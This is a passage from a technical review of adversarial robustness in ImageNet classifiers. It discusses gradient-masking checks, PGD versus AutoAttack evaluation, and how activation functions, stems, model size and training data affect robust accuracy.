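| transferred perturbations | do no better than the gradient attack | do better |
| smoothed surrogate | changes little | accuracy drops sharply |
| AutoAttack | accuracy drops by a few points | accuracy drops by much more |

Adding steps to an attack shows whether it has converged, but not whether a better attack would lower accuracy further. Croce and Hein attacked 43 networks with PGD on the cross-entropy loss, and the best fixed step size left an average accuracy of 54.8%. Adjusting the step size during the attack lowered this to 54.0%, and also changing the loss lowered it to 48.5%. Accuracy can therefore level off several points too high, because the extra steps all maximize the same poor loss.

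Enlarging the radius works as a test because a large enough perturbation must defeat any classifier. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey. The network must then give them all the same answer, which on ImageNet is right for one picture in 1,000. If measured accuracy stays well above that level, the attack has failed. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on ballots, reports such failures. At a radius of 255/255, a ResNet-20 kept some accuracy against every multi-step attack that used the cross-entropy loss, and 16% against one of them.

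Gradient-free attacks try changes to the image and keep the ones that raise the loss. An attacker who knows the gradient can do the same, so gradient attacks should do at least as well, and if they do worse, that is a sign of masking. The ImageNet model that Croce and Hein tested shows no such sign, because the gradient-free Square Attack did much worse on it than the gradient attacks. But Square Attack is usually weaker than gradient attacks, so it exposes only severe masking.

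An attacker can also build a perturbation on another network, whose gradients work, and transfer it to the one under test. This is a weak check for ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%, and most of the ImageNet figures at 4/255 are below that.

*RobustBlack* (2024) shows how little a transfer test can detect. On four robust ImageNet networks, two ConvNeXts and two Swin transformers, AutoAttack succeeded on 26% to 28% of the images, while MI-FGSM, a standard transferred attack, succeeded on fewer than 1%. A network with badly masked gradients could have passed the transfer test just as easily.

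One test for gradient masking is an attack that uses the real network in the forward pass but, in the backward pass, replaces the slope of a suspect layer with that of a similar smooth function. If this attack lowers accuracy much more than one using the true slopes, some of the network's apparent robustness came from gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function in both passes works much worse or not at all, because the attack then targets a different network.

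*Keep It Real* (2025) applied this comparison to defences that compress and reconstruct each image before classifying it. For one defence, attacks with the true gradients were the strongest or a close second, which suggests genuine robustness. But at a radius of 16/255, an attack through a substitute network was sometimes stronger, so the result of the comparison can depend on the radius.

Passing all of these checks does not prove that a network is robust, because an untried attack could still succeed. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have come to treat the five warning signs as a sufficient test. They argue that the signs don't cover every case, especially for networks that add random noise. Athalye and colleagues had warned of this themselves.

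### Checking the SiLU ResNet-50

Xie and colleagues ran three checks on the ResNet-50 with SiLU. They began with the number of attack steps at 4/255:

| PGD steps | Robust accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.7% | |
| 10 | 43.7% | −5.0 |
| 50 | 42.7% | −1.0 |
| 200 | 42.3% | −0.4 |

Increasing the attack from 50 to 200 steps lowers accuracy by less than half a point, so further steps would probably change little. The network also passes the radius check, since its accuracy fell by more than 25 points when the perturbation limit rose from 4/255 to 8/255 and reached zero at 16/255.

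Their last check, the weakest of the three, was the loss plot, where SiLU gave a smoother surface than ReLU around one picture. They report the same for other pictures and other smooth functions. But a plot shows only two directions out of 150,528, and it can miss sudden changes if its grid is too coarse. The jumps in the k-winners-take-all network happened within an input change about 16 times smaller than 4/255.

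All of the attacks in these checks use PGD, with gradients from the network itself. Xie and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on their CIFAR-10 networks, so their paper gives no AutoAttack score to compare with the 42.3%. Related networks allow a rough estimate. Peng and colleagues list a ResNet-50 with GELU, trained by another group, at 40.3% under PGD-100 and 35.5% under AutoAttack, a gap of 4.8 points. Their table gives the PGD figure under a limit of 2/255, but its size fits 4/255. Their own ResNet-50 with ReLU has a gap of 4.0 points. With similar gaps, the SiLU network would score about 38% under AutoAttack.

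SiLU's 9.3-point gain over ReLU would remain if a stronger attack lowered both networks' accuracy by a similar amount. For masking to explain the whole gain, PGD would have to overstate the SiLU network's robust accuracy by 9.3 points more than the ReLU network's. That difference would be much larger than any found here between comparable ImageNet networks.

Xie and colleagues used one-step training, which calls for some caution because it can produce larger gaps between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with a one-step method. At 8/255, the network scored 51.3% under PGD-50 and 42.4% under AutoAttack, a gap of 8.9 points. Under the pessimistic assumption that the SiLU network had a gap that large and the ReLU network a gap of 4.0, the gain would shrink from 9.3 to 4.4 points, almost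 half its original size.

*On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* provides the closest direct test. It replaced ReLU with GELU and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD. The swap raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points with the original stem, which is within sampling error, and by 6.0 points with a patchify stem. Smooth activations can therefore help under strong attacks, but the training runs were short and none of the networks used SiLU.

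### PGD and AutoAttack on the redesigned ResNets

A comparison between two networks needs less than an exact robust accuracy for each. Let P be a network's accuracy under PGD and A its accuracy under AutoAttack. Then

$$P_{\text{new}}-P_{\text{old}}=(A_{\text{new}}-A_{\text{old}})+\big[(P_{\text{new}}-A_{\text{new}})-(P_{\text{old}}-A_{\text{old}})\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the gap between the two attacks. If the new component masks gradients, this gap should grow, and part of the PGD gain will disappear under AutoAttack. If the gap stays the same, the term is zero.

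Peng and colleagues report results under both attacks for three networks, before and after changing depth and width, the stem, channel attention and the activation function together. They trained these networks with multi-step adversarial training and attacked them at 4/255.

| Network | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.0% | 35.0% | 4.0 |
| ResNet-50, redesigned | 47.8% | 44.1% | 3.6 |
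| ResNet-101 | 43.2% | 39.8% | 3.4 |
| ResNet-101, redesigned | 49.3% | 46.3% | 3.0 |
| WRN-101-2 | 45.3% | 42.0% | 3.3 |
| WRN-101-2, redesigned | 51.0% | 48.9% | 2.1 |

ResNet-50 gained 8.8 points under PGD and 9.2 under AutoAttack, which narrowed the gap between its two accuracies by 0.4 points. The gap also narrowed for the other two networks, so all three gained slightly more under AutoAttack than under PGD. Gradient masking would have produced larger gains under PGD.

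Testing at larger radii also shows no sign of gradient masking. The PGD-100 accuracy of the redesigned ResNet-50 falls from 60.1% at 2/255 to 47.8% at 4/255 and 21.8% at 8/255. The unmodified network's accuracy falls similarly, and neither levels off over this range.

This result is for all the changes combined. Peng and colleagues tested the individual components on ImageNet only with PGD-10, so there is no AutoAttack figure for SiLU, the stem or channel attention alone. In the three pairs above, the gap moved by 0.4 to 1.2 points. If a single component can move it by as much, a PGD-10 gain of 3 points is probably real, but a gain of less than a point could come from the attack rather than from better robustness.

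In their fast one-step runs, ShuffleNet V2, a small network designed to need little computation, reached 50.0% clean accuracy but only 0.01% under PGD-10, even at 2/255. MobileNet V2, which is also small, kept 31.2% under the same attack. ShuffleNet's failure looks like catastrophic overfitting, so the same training recipe can work for one architecture and fail on another. Ten steps of PGD were enough to expose it. SqueezeNet failed differently. It scored 0.10% on both clean and perturbed images, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, so it never learned the task.

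### Do smooth activations make a network easier to attack?

Xie and colleagues argue that smooth activation functions give the attacker better gradients, unlike older defences that used non-differentiable operations to degrade them. If so, PGD should estimate the true robust accuracy of a SiLU network more closely than that of a ReLU network, and the measured gain should, if anything, be smaller than the real one.

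The evidence weakly supports this. Softened slopes lowered an adversarially trained ReLU network's accuracy under one attack step by only 0.7 points, so the kink did little to weaken that attack. Xie and colleagues didn't repeat the test with PGD-200. The gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack also narrowed in all three of Peng and colleagues' networks after changes that included SiLU, but any of the other changes could have caused this.

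The argument fails as a general rule because smoothness only requires the first derivative to be continuous. It doesn't limit how fast that derivative changes. Suppose the loss depends on a single pixel value x as

$$L(x)=x+0.002\,\sin(1000x)$$

This function has derivatives of every order, but its gradient can still mislead an attack. Its slope is 1 + 2cos(1000x), which is negative at one third of all starting points. From any of those points, a full step in the direction of the gradient's sign lowers x by 4/255 (0.0157), which lowers the loss. Raising x by 4/255 would have raised the loss by at least 0.0117, since the sine term can take away at most 0.004. Real activation functions such as SiLU bend far more gently, but a deep network multiplies many slopes together, and no theorem guarantees that the product changes slowly.

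A smooth activation function removes one source of bad gradients but does not prevent the other causes of masking. The example with class scores 40 times too large involves no kink. Weak training attacks can also make smooth networks fail, as catastrophic overfitting in a ConvNeXt-T showed. Networks with smooth activation functions therefore still need the full set of checks.

### How far to trust AutoAttack

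AutoAttack remains the standard test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses AutoAttack scores from RobustBench to compare 186 robust networks, 30 of them trained for ImageNet at 4/255. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum requirement for new defences, and explicitly not as the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack's main weakness is that its settings are fixed. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen published defences they examined, nearly all of which had already been tested with attacks adapted to them, and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". In Croce and Hein's own results, their self-adjusting PGD outperformed six fixed versions on most networks, but the exceptions were mainly networks with masked gradients, where a crude, very large step worked better. The gradient-based part of AutoAttack is therefore least reliable on networks with masked gradients, where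 a good test matters most, and the gradient-free Square Attack has to make up for it.

AutoAttack also targets only nine of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes for each picture. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) keeps the self-adjusting PGD but chooses the target classes differently. Its attack fooled every robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet network in its comparison on more pictures than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack therefore still slightly overestimates robust accuracy, but this affects a comparison between two networks only if the overestimate differs between them.

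Other work suggests that AutoAttack's estimates are roughly accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes BETA, an attack that optimises for classification errors directly rather than through a stand-in such as the cross-entropy loss. With a standard optimiser and no restarts, it gave the same robust accuracy as AutoAttack. This agreement makes a large error in the estimates less likely, though two attacks with different objectives could still fail on the same images.

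Gradient masking can depend more on the training method than on the network's layers. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites evidence that TRADES training masks gradients at some settings of batch size, learning rate and penalty weight. Two architectures trained with the same TRADES settings could then differ in how much they mask, and in a PGD comparison this would look like a difference in robustness due to architecture.

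AutoAttack figures aren't always comparable either. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, one of the four attacks, because it was much less effective than the others on the networks tested. The resulting accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. This doesn't affect comparisons within the paper, which tests every network the same way, but it does affect comparisons with RobustBench scores. Even the full attack gives slightly different results with newer versions of software libraries, as *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* notes. The convolutional stem's smallest gain in ConvNeXt-T is also about half a point, so a comparison between papers can't confirm a gain that small.

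Simpler tests often agree with AutoAttack on broad rankings. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared its own protocol, which combines one-step and PGD attacks, with AutoAttack across many training methods and architectures, and nearly all of its conclusions were the same. In two setups, robustness improved under the simpler protocol and stayed unchanged under AutoAttack, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The study didn't use AutoAttack as its main test because AutoAttack reduced nearly every network without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which left little to compare.

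The leading networks can rank differently under AutoAttack than under attacks that have no access to their gradients. In *RobustBlack*, AutoAttack succeeded on 25.5% of images against one network, the lowest rate in the comparison, but that network did worse than other leading networks against attacks without gradient access. It combines a robust network with a standard one, and those attacks often build their perturbations on standard networks.

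## Do the gains add up, and do they last in large models?

In ResNet-50, most of the gains add up. When Peng and colleagues combined new depths and widths, a convolutional stem, squeeze-and-excitation and SiLU, robust accuracy rose by 9.1 points, about 70% of the sum of the separate gains. The same changes added 6 to 7 points to larger ResNets. But the convolutional stem's ℓ∞ gain disappears in larger ConvNeXts, and among the most robust ImageNet networks, size, data and training recipe account for more of the differences in robustness than any single component.

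### Four changes to ResNet-50

Peng and colleagues made the changes one after another and trained each model with their fast one-step recipe. The table gives accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255 after each change. The last column is the gain from making the same change to an unmodified ResNet-50.

| Change, in order | PGD-10 | Gain in points | Share of total gain | Gain on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
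| none | 30.6% | | | |
| depth and width | 33.9% | 3.3 | 36% | 3.3 |
| convolutional stem | 34.9% | 1.0 | 11% | 2.5 and 1.5 |
| squeeze-and-excitation | 36.4% | 1.5 | 17% | 2.0 |
| SiLU | 39.7% | 3.2 | 36% | 3.5 |

The two parts of the stem, postponed downsampling and 96 output channels, were tested one at a time, so the stem has two separate gains. The separate gains sum to 12.8 points, but the changes together gave 9.1. The stem accounts for 2.9 points of the 3.7-point difference. Postponed downsampling and the new depths both add processing while the feature map still has high resolution, so their gains may partly overlap. The gains from the two parts of the stem may also overlap.

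Each change's share of the total gain depends on the order in which the changes were added. Depth, width and stem together gained 4.3 points. If the stem had come first, postponed downsampling alone would have gained 2.5 points, leaving at most 1.8 for depth and width unless the wider stem hurt performance. SiLU's share is the most certain, because SiLU was added last and still gained almost as much as it does alone.

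Each change's share of the total gain also depends on the strength of the attack. Squeeze-and-excitation supplied 27% of the gain at 2/255 but only 9% at 8/255, while SiLU's share rose from 29% to 40%. Squeeze-and-excitation mainly makes the network a better classifier. It raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points, more than any other change, but the fraction of correct predictions that stayed correct under attack at 4/255 rose only from 60.2% to 60.5%. SiLU then raised that fraction to 63.9%.

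### Full training and larger ResNets

The three pairs of ResNets used above to check for gradient masking had full multi-step training from random weights. The table compares their AutoAttack gains at 4/255 with the gains under the fast recipe.

| Network | Original | Redesigned | Gain in points | Gain with fast training (PGD-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.0% | 44.1% | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 39.8% | 46.3% | 6.5 | 8.2 |
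| WRN-101-2 | 42.0% | 48.9% | 6.9 | 7.6 |

The gain is smaller in the two larger networks under both recipes but is still far larger than the sampling error. Clean accuracy also rose, by 4.1 to 6.3 points. The redesigned ResNet-50, with 26 million parameters, is 2.1 points more robust than the original WRN-101-2, which has 127 million.

Comparing networks by parameter count makes the redesign look more efficient than it is, because it also needs more computation. The same group published an earlier version of this work, RobArch, also in 2023. Singh and colleagues include two RobArch networks in their comparison, with 26 and 104 million parameters. These networks' AutoAttack scores, 44.1% and 48.9%, match those of the redesigned ResNet-50 and WRN-101-2, so they are probably the same or very similar networks. The smaller one takes 6.3 billion FLOPs, 54% more than the original ResNet-50.

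Comparing ResNet-50 with ResNet-101 gives a rough estimate of how much that extra computation helps. ResNet-101 uses 7.9 billion FLOPs and is 4.8 points more robust than ResNet-50 in Peng and colleagues' full training. If robust accuracy grows with the logarithm of FLOPs between the two, a ResNet with 6.3 billion FLOPs would be about 3 points more robust than ResNet-50. The design itself would then account for about 6 of the 9.2 points.

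The redesign helps against attacks that weren't used in training, but making the network larger doesn't add to that benefit. The smaller RobArch network scored 39.9% against ℓ2 attacks and 15.5% against ℓ1 attacks, while a ResNet-50 from another group, also trained with three attack steps, scored 18.9% and 3.8%. The larger RobArch network, with four times the parameters, scored 39.5% and 14.7%.

### The same redesign with more data

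Peng and colleagues tested the redesign with additional training data only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where they added images from a generative model. These are the gains in AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Network | Parameters | No generated images | 1 million generated images | 50 million generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 37 million | 3.5 | 3.5 | not tested |
| WRN-34-12 | 67 million | 2.4 | 2.9 | not tested |
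| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The gain from the redesign shrinks as the network grows, and in the largest network it also shrinks as the training data grows. With 50 million generated images, it is close to the run-to-run variation that other researchers report for CIFAR-10. Going from 1 million to 50 million images raised the unmodified WRN-70-16 by 5.7 points, from 65.0% to 70.7%, which is about 15 times what the redesign added with 50 million images.

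A plausible reason is that a better design and more data partly fix the same weakness, so whichever is added second has less to improve. The pattern may not hold on ImageNet, where networks underfit more and the redesign gave much larger gains to begin with.

### Architecture against recipe

Changes to the training recipe alone added 11.9 points to the AutoAttack accuracy of Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem, which started at 37.6%. Initial weights from clean training raised accuracy to 42.2%, heavy augmentation raised it to 47.5%, and training for 300 epochs instead of 50 raised it to 49.5%. By comparison, the convolutional stem added between 0.5 and 1.0 points at each stage.

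The stem is a small change, however, and replacing the whole body is a much larger one. Singh and colleagues' comparison includes results from other groups, which allow a rough path from a ResNet-50 to their best small network:

| Network and training | AutoAttack | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 epochs, one attack step | 35.5% | |
| ConvNeXt-T, 110 epochs, one attack step | 44.4% | 8.9 |
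| the same network with Singh and colleagues' recipe | 48.6% | 4.2 |
| + convolutional stem | 49.5% | 0.9 |
| + third attack step | 50.2% | 0.7 |

On this path, architecture seems to account for 9.8 of the 14.6 points. But the first two networks come from different groups whose training recipes differ in more than the number of epochs, so the 8.9 points aren't due to architecture alone.

ConvNeXt-T's advantage also depends heavily on the training recipe. With Singh and colleagues' simplest recipe, the patchify ConvNeXt-T scored 37.1%, only 1.6 points more than the ResNet-50 in the table. With Peng and colleagues' fast recipe, it scored 20 points less than a ResNet-50. A reported gap between ConvNeXt and ResNet therefore means little without the training recipe.

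Within the ResNet family, the gains from architecture and training come much closer to adding up. Going from fast to full training raised the robust accuracy of the original ResNet-50 from 30.6% to 39.0% and that of the redesigned one from 39.7% to 47.8%, so both gained just over 8 points. The attack also changed, from PGD-10 to the stronger PGD-100. Singh and colleagues didn't train any ResNets, so their results don't show how much of ConvNeXt's lead a ResNet-50 trained with their recipe could recover.

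A good recipe can also make up for a large difference in size. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their ConvNeXt-T (28.6 million parameters) with a convolutional stem for 25 epochs at a radius of 8/255, and it reached 29.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. XCiT-L12, a hybrid network with 104 million parameters that another group trained from scratch at that radius, reached 28.7%.

### The convolutional stem in larger networks

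Singh and colleagues trained three sizes of ViT and three of ConvNeXt, each with both types of stem. Every network started from clean weights and had 50 epochs of adversarial training with two attack steps and heavy augmentation. The table gives the change in AutoAttack accuracy, in points, from replacing the patchify stem with a convolutional one.

| Network | Parameters | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 2 | ℓ1 75 |
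|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22 million | +4.8 | +9.8 | +9.7 |
| ViT-M | 39 million | +1.6 | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| ViT-B | 87 million | +2.6 | +2.2 | −1.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 million | +1.0 | +9.7 | +9.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 million | +0.1 | +7.0 | +6.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 0.0 | +1.5 | +1.1 |

In ConvNeXt, the ℓ∞ gain is never much larger than the sampling error, and it disappears by the second size. ViT-B still gains 2.6 points, about half as much as ViT-S. ViT-M gains 1 point less than ViT-B, but that difference is too small to mean much.

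The ℓ2 gains persist to larger model sizes in ConvNeXt than in ViT, but they also shrink. The gain is 7 points in ConvNeXt-S and only 1.5 in ConvNeXt-B. Singh and colleagues had to add a third layer to the stem to reach 1.5 points, because the two-layer stem from ConvNeXt-T raised ConvNeXt-B's ℓ2 accuracy by just 0.4. In the two larger ViTs, the convolutional stem lowered ℓ1 accuracy.

The gap between the two stems closes mostly because the patchify networks improve more with size. As ConvNeXt grows from T to S to B, the ℓ2 accuracy of the patchify version rises from 38.1% to 43.8% to 48.5%, while the version with a convolutional stem stays between 47.8% and 50.9%. A larger body apparently learns much of what the convolutional stem supplies in a small one, so the stem helps most in small networks.

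All of these runs were short, and the stem may matter more in long ones. Another group's ConvNeXt-B with a patchify stem, trained for 300 epochs with three attack steps, scored 44.7% under ℓ2 attacks. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, trained for 250 epochs with three steps, scored 49.4%. This 4.7-point gap is about three times the gap after 50 epochs, though the training recipes also differ.

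### ConvNeXt-B against Swin-B

The 300-epoch ConvNeXt-B comes from a 2023 benchmark by Chang Liu, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues, who also trained a Swin-B. Singh and colleagues list both alongside their own networks. All the networks below have 87 to 89 million parameters. The passes column gives the number of forward-backward pass pairs per image over the whole adversarial training run.

| Network | Stem | Passes | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 2 | ℓ1 75 |
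|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B (Chang Liu's group) | patchify | 1,200 | 55.8% | 44.7% | 21.2% |
| Swin-B (Chang Liu's group) | patchify | 1,200 | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B (Singh's group), two attack steps | convolutional | 750 | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B (Singh's group), three attack steps | convolutional | 1,000 | 56.3% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| ViT-B (Singh's group) | convolutional | 750 | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

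The first four networks all reach about 56% accuracy under ℓ∞, within half a point of each other, which is less than the standard error from 5,000 test images. They come from two research groups, use two kinds of stem, and include both convolution and windowed attention. At this size and with a strong recipe, ℓ∞ accuracy hardly depends on these choices. The convolutional stem may have reduced the training needed, since Singh and colleagues' two-step run reached the same accuracy with 38% fewer passes, but their other recipe choices could also explain that.

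The differences reappear under the other attacks, where ViT-B's lead over ConvNeXt-B holds against Swin-B too.

### The leaders in 2026

RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard has changed little recently. Bunzel found 30 networks on it in 2026, the newest from 2024, with an average AutoAttack accuracy of 46.7% at 4/255. The top network was a Swin-L with 62.1% robust and 78.8% clean accuracy. Amini and colleagues made it using MeanSparse, which sparsifies a network's features after training.

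Many of the top entries are closely related. Reznik and colleagues searched the 24 highest-ranked networks in February 2025 for ones independent of the ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L they were studying. They excluded seven: those two networks, their smaller B versions, and three networks built on the L versions' trained weights. ConvNeXt and Swin therefore rank highly partly because one group chose to train them for a long time.

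ConvNeXt and Swin have several architectural choices in common:

- They use GELU, a smooth activation function.
- They shrink the grid over four stages.
- They put most of their blocks in the third stage and few in the last. Peng and colleagues give Swin's ratio of computation across the stages as 1:1:3:1 or 1:1:9:1, and ConvNeXt copied it.

The redesigned ResNet-50 has the same features, with SiLU as its smooth activation function and 13 of its 27 blocks in the third stage. Three successful designs now share these features, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the features cause the robustness, because ConvNeXt and Swin were designed for clean accuracy and nobody has removed the features one at a time from an adversarially trained network of that size.

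The top models on the leaderboard differ in their stems and their use of attention. Swin and ConvNeXt have patchify stems by default, while Singh and colleagues' competitive ConvNeXts have convolutional ones. Neither family uses squeeze-and-excitation, so a network can rank at the top without it.

### Size and data

Larger models still do better, but each increase in size adds less. In Singh and colleagues' long runs with convolutional stems, ConvNeXt-T reached 49.5% and ConvNeXt-B, which has three times the parameters, reached 56.1%. ConvNeXt-L has more than twice the parameters of ConvNeXt-B and reached 57.7%, only 1.6 points more.

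The most robust ImageNet network discussed here is the ViT-H that Wang, Li and colleagues trained in 2024, which isn't on the leaderboard. It scored 69.8% under AutoAttack, 7.7 points above Bunzel's first place. Its higher input resolution of 336 pixels probably accounts for a point or two of that lead. The rest must come mainly from its size and training data, since its architecture has none of the features that the smaller studies single out as especially robust.

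The ViT-H's PGD-20 accuracy rose by 13.3 points when billions of web images were added to its ImageNet training data, with no change in architecture. The model was also trained for longer, so the effects of data and training length can't be separated, but no architectural change in a network of this size has come close to that gain. Increasing the network's size also helped only when the data grew with it, since on ImageNet alone the ViT-H barely beat the smaller ViT-L.

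Architecture may still matter. Wang, Li and colleagues didn't train a ConvNeXt or a ViT with a convolutional stem on the same web images, so a better design might add several points there too, although the CIFAR-10 results suggest that the gain would be small. All but one of the 30 leaderboard networks were trained on ImageNet alone, and in that setting a redesign adds 9 points to a ResNet-50, more than ConvNeXt gains from tripling its parameters.

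Fine-tuning on small datasets gives a similar picture of size. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* ranks 80 combinations of pre-trained network and loss on six datasets and five test conditions (clean images, three kinds of adversarial attack and common corruptions). Averaging accuracy over all 30 cases gives these results for the best combination in each size class:

| Size class | Best network | Average accuracy |
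|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 million parameters | CoaT-tiny, a hybrid | 53% |
| 25 to 30 million | ConvNeXt-T | 55% |
| 80 to 90 million | ConvNeXt-B | 66% |

A well-chosen hybrid with under 10 million parameters nearly matched the best network three times its size, so among small networks, architecture can partly make up for size. None of these small networks came near the winning ConvNeXt-B, which had the advantages of greater size and ordinary pre-training on ImageNet-22K, a much larger dataset than ImageNet.

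In that study, going from medium to large networks improved the scores by 12% with adversarial pre-training and by 43% with ordinary supervised pre-training. The medium networks with adversarial pre-training were already strong, which left less room to improve. When the researchers allowed only five epochs of fine-tuning, or retrained only the final layer, networks with adversarial pre-training took the first three places.

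Whether network size or training data helps more depends on the kind of robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image classifiers, most of them without adversarial training, on visible changes such as geometric masks, corruptions and altered styles. The attacks' success rate fell by about 3 points for every tenfold increase in training data and by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. In the ViT-H results, by contrast, data mattered far more than size. Larger networks in the 2025 sample also tended to have more training data, so each slope partly reflects the effect of the other factor. The attacks also had no ℓ∞ limit.
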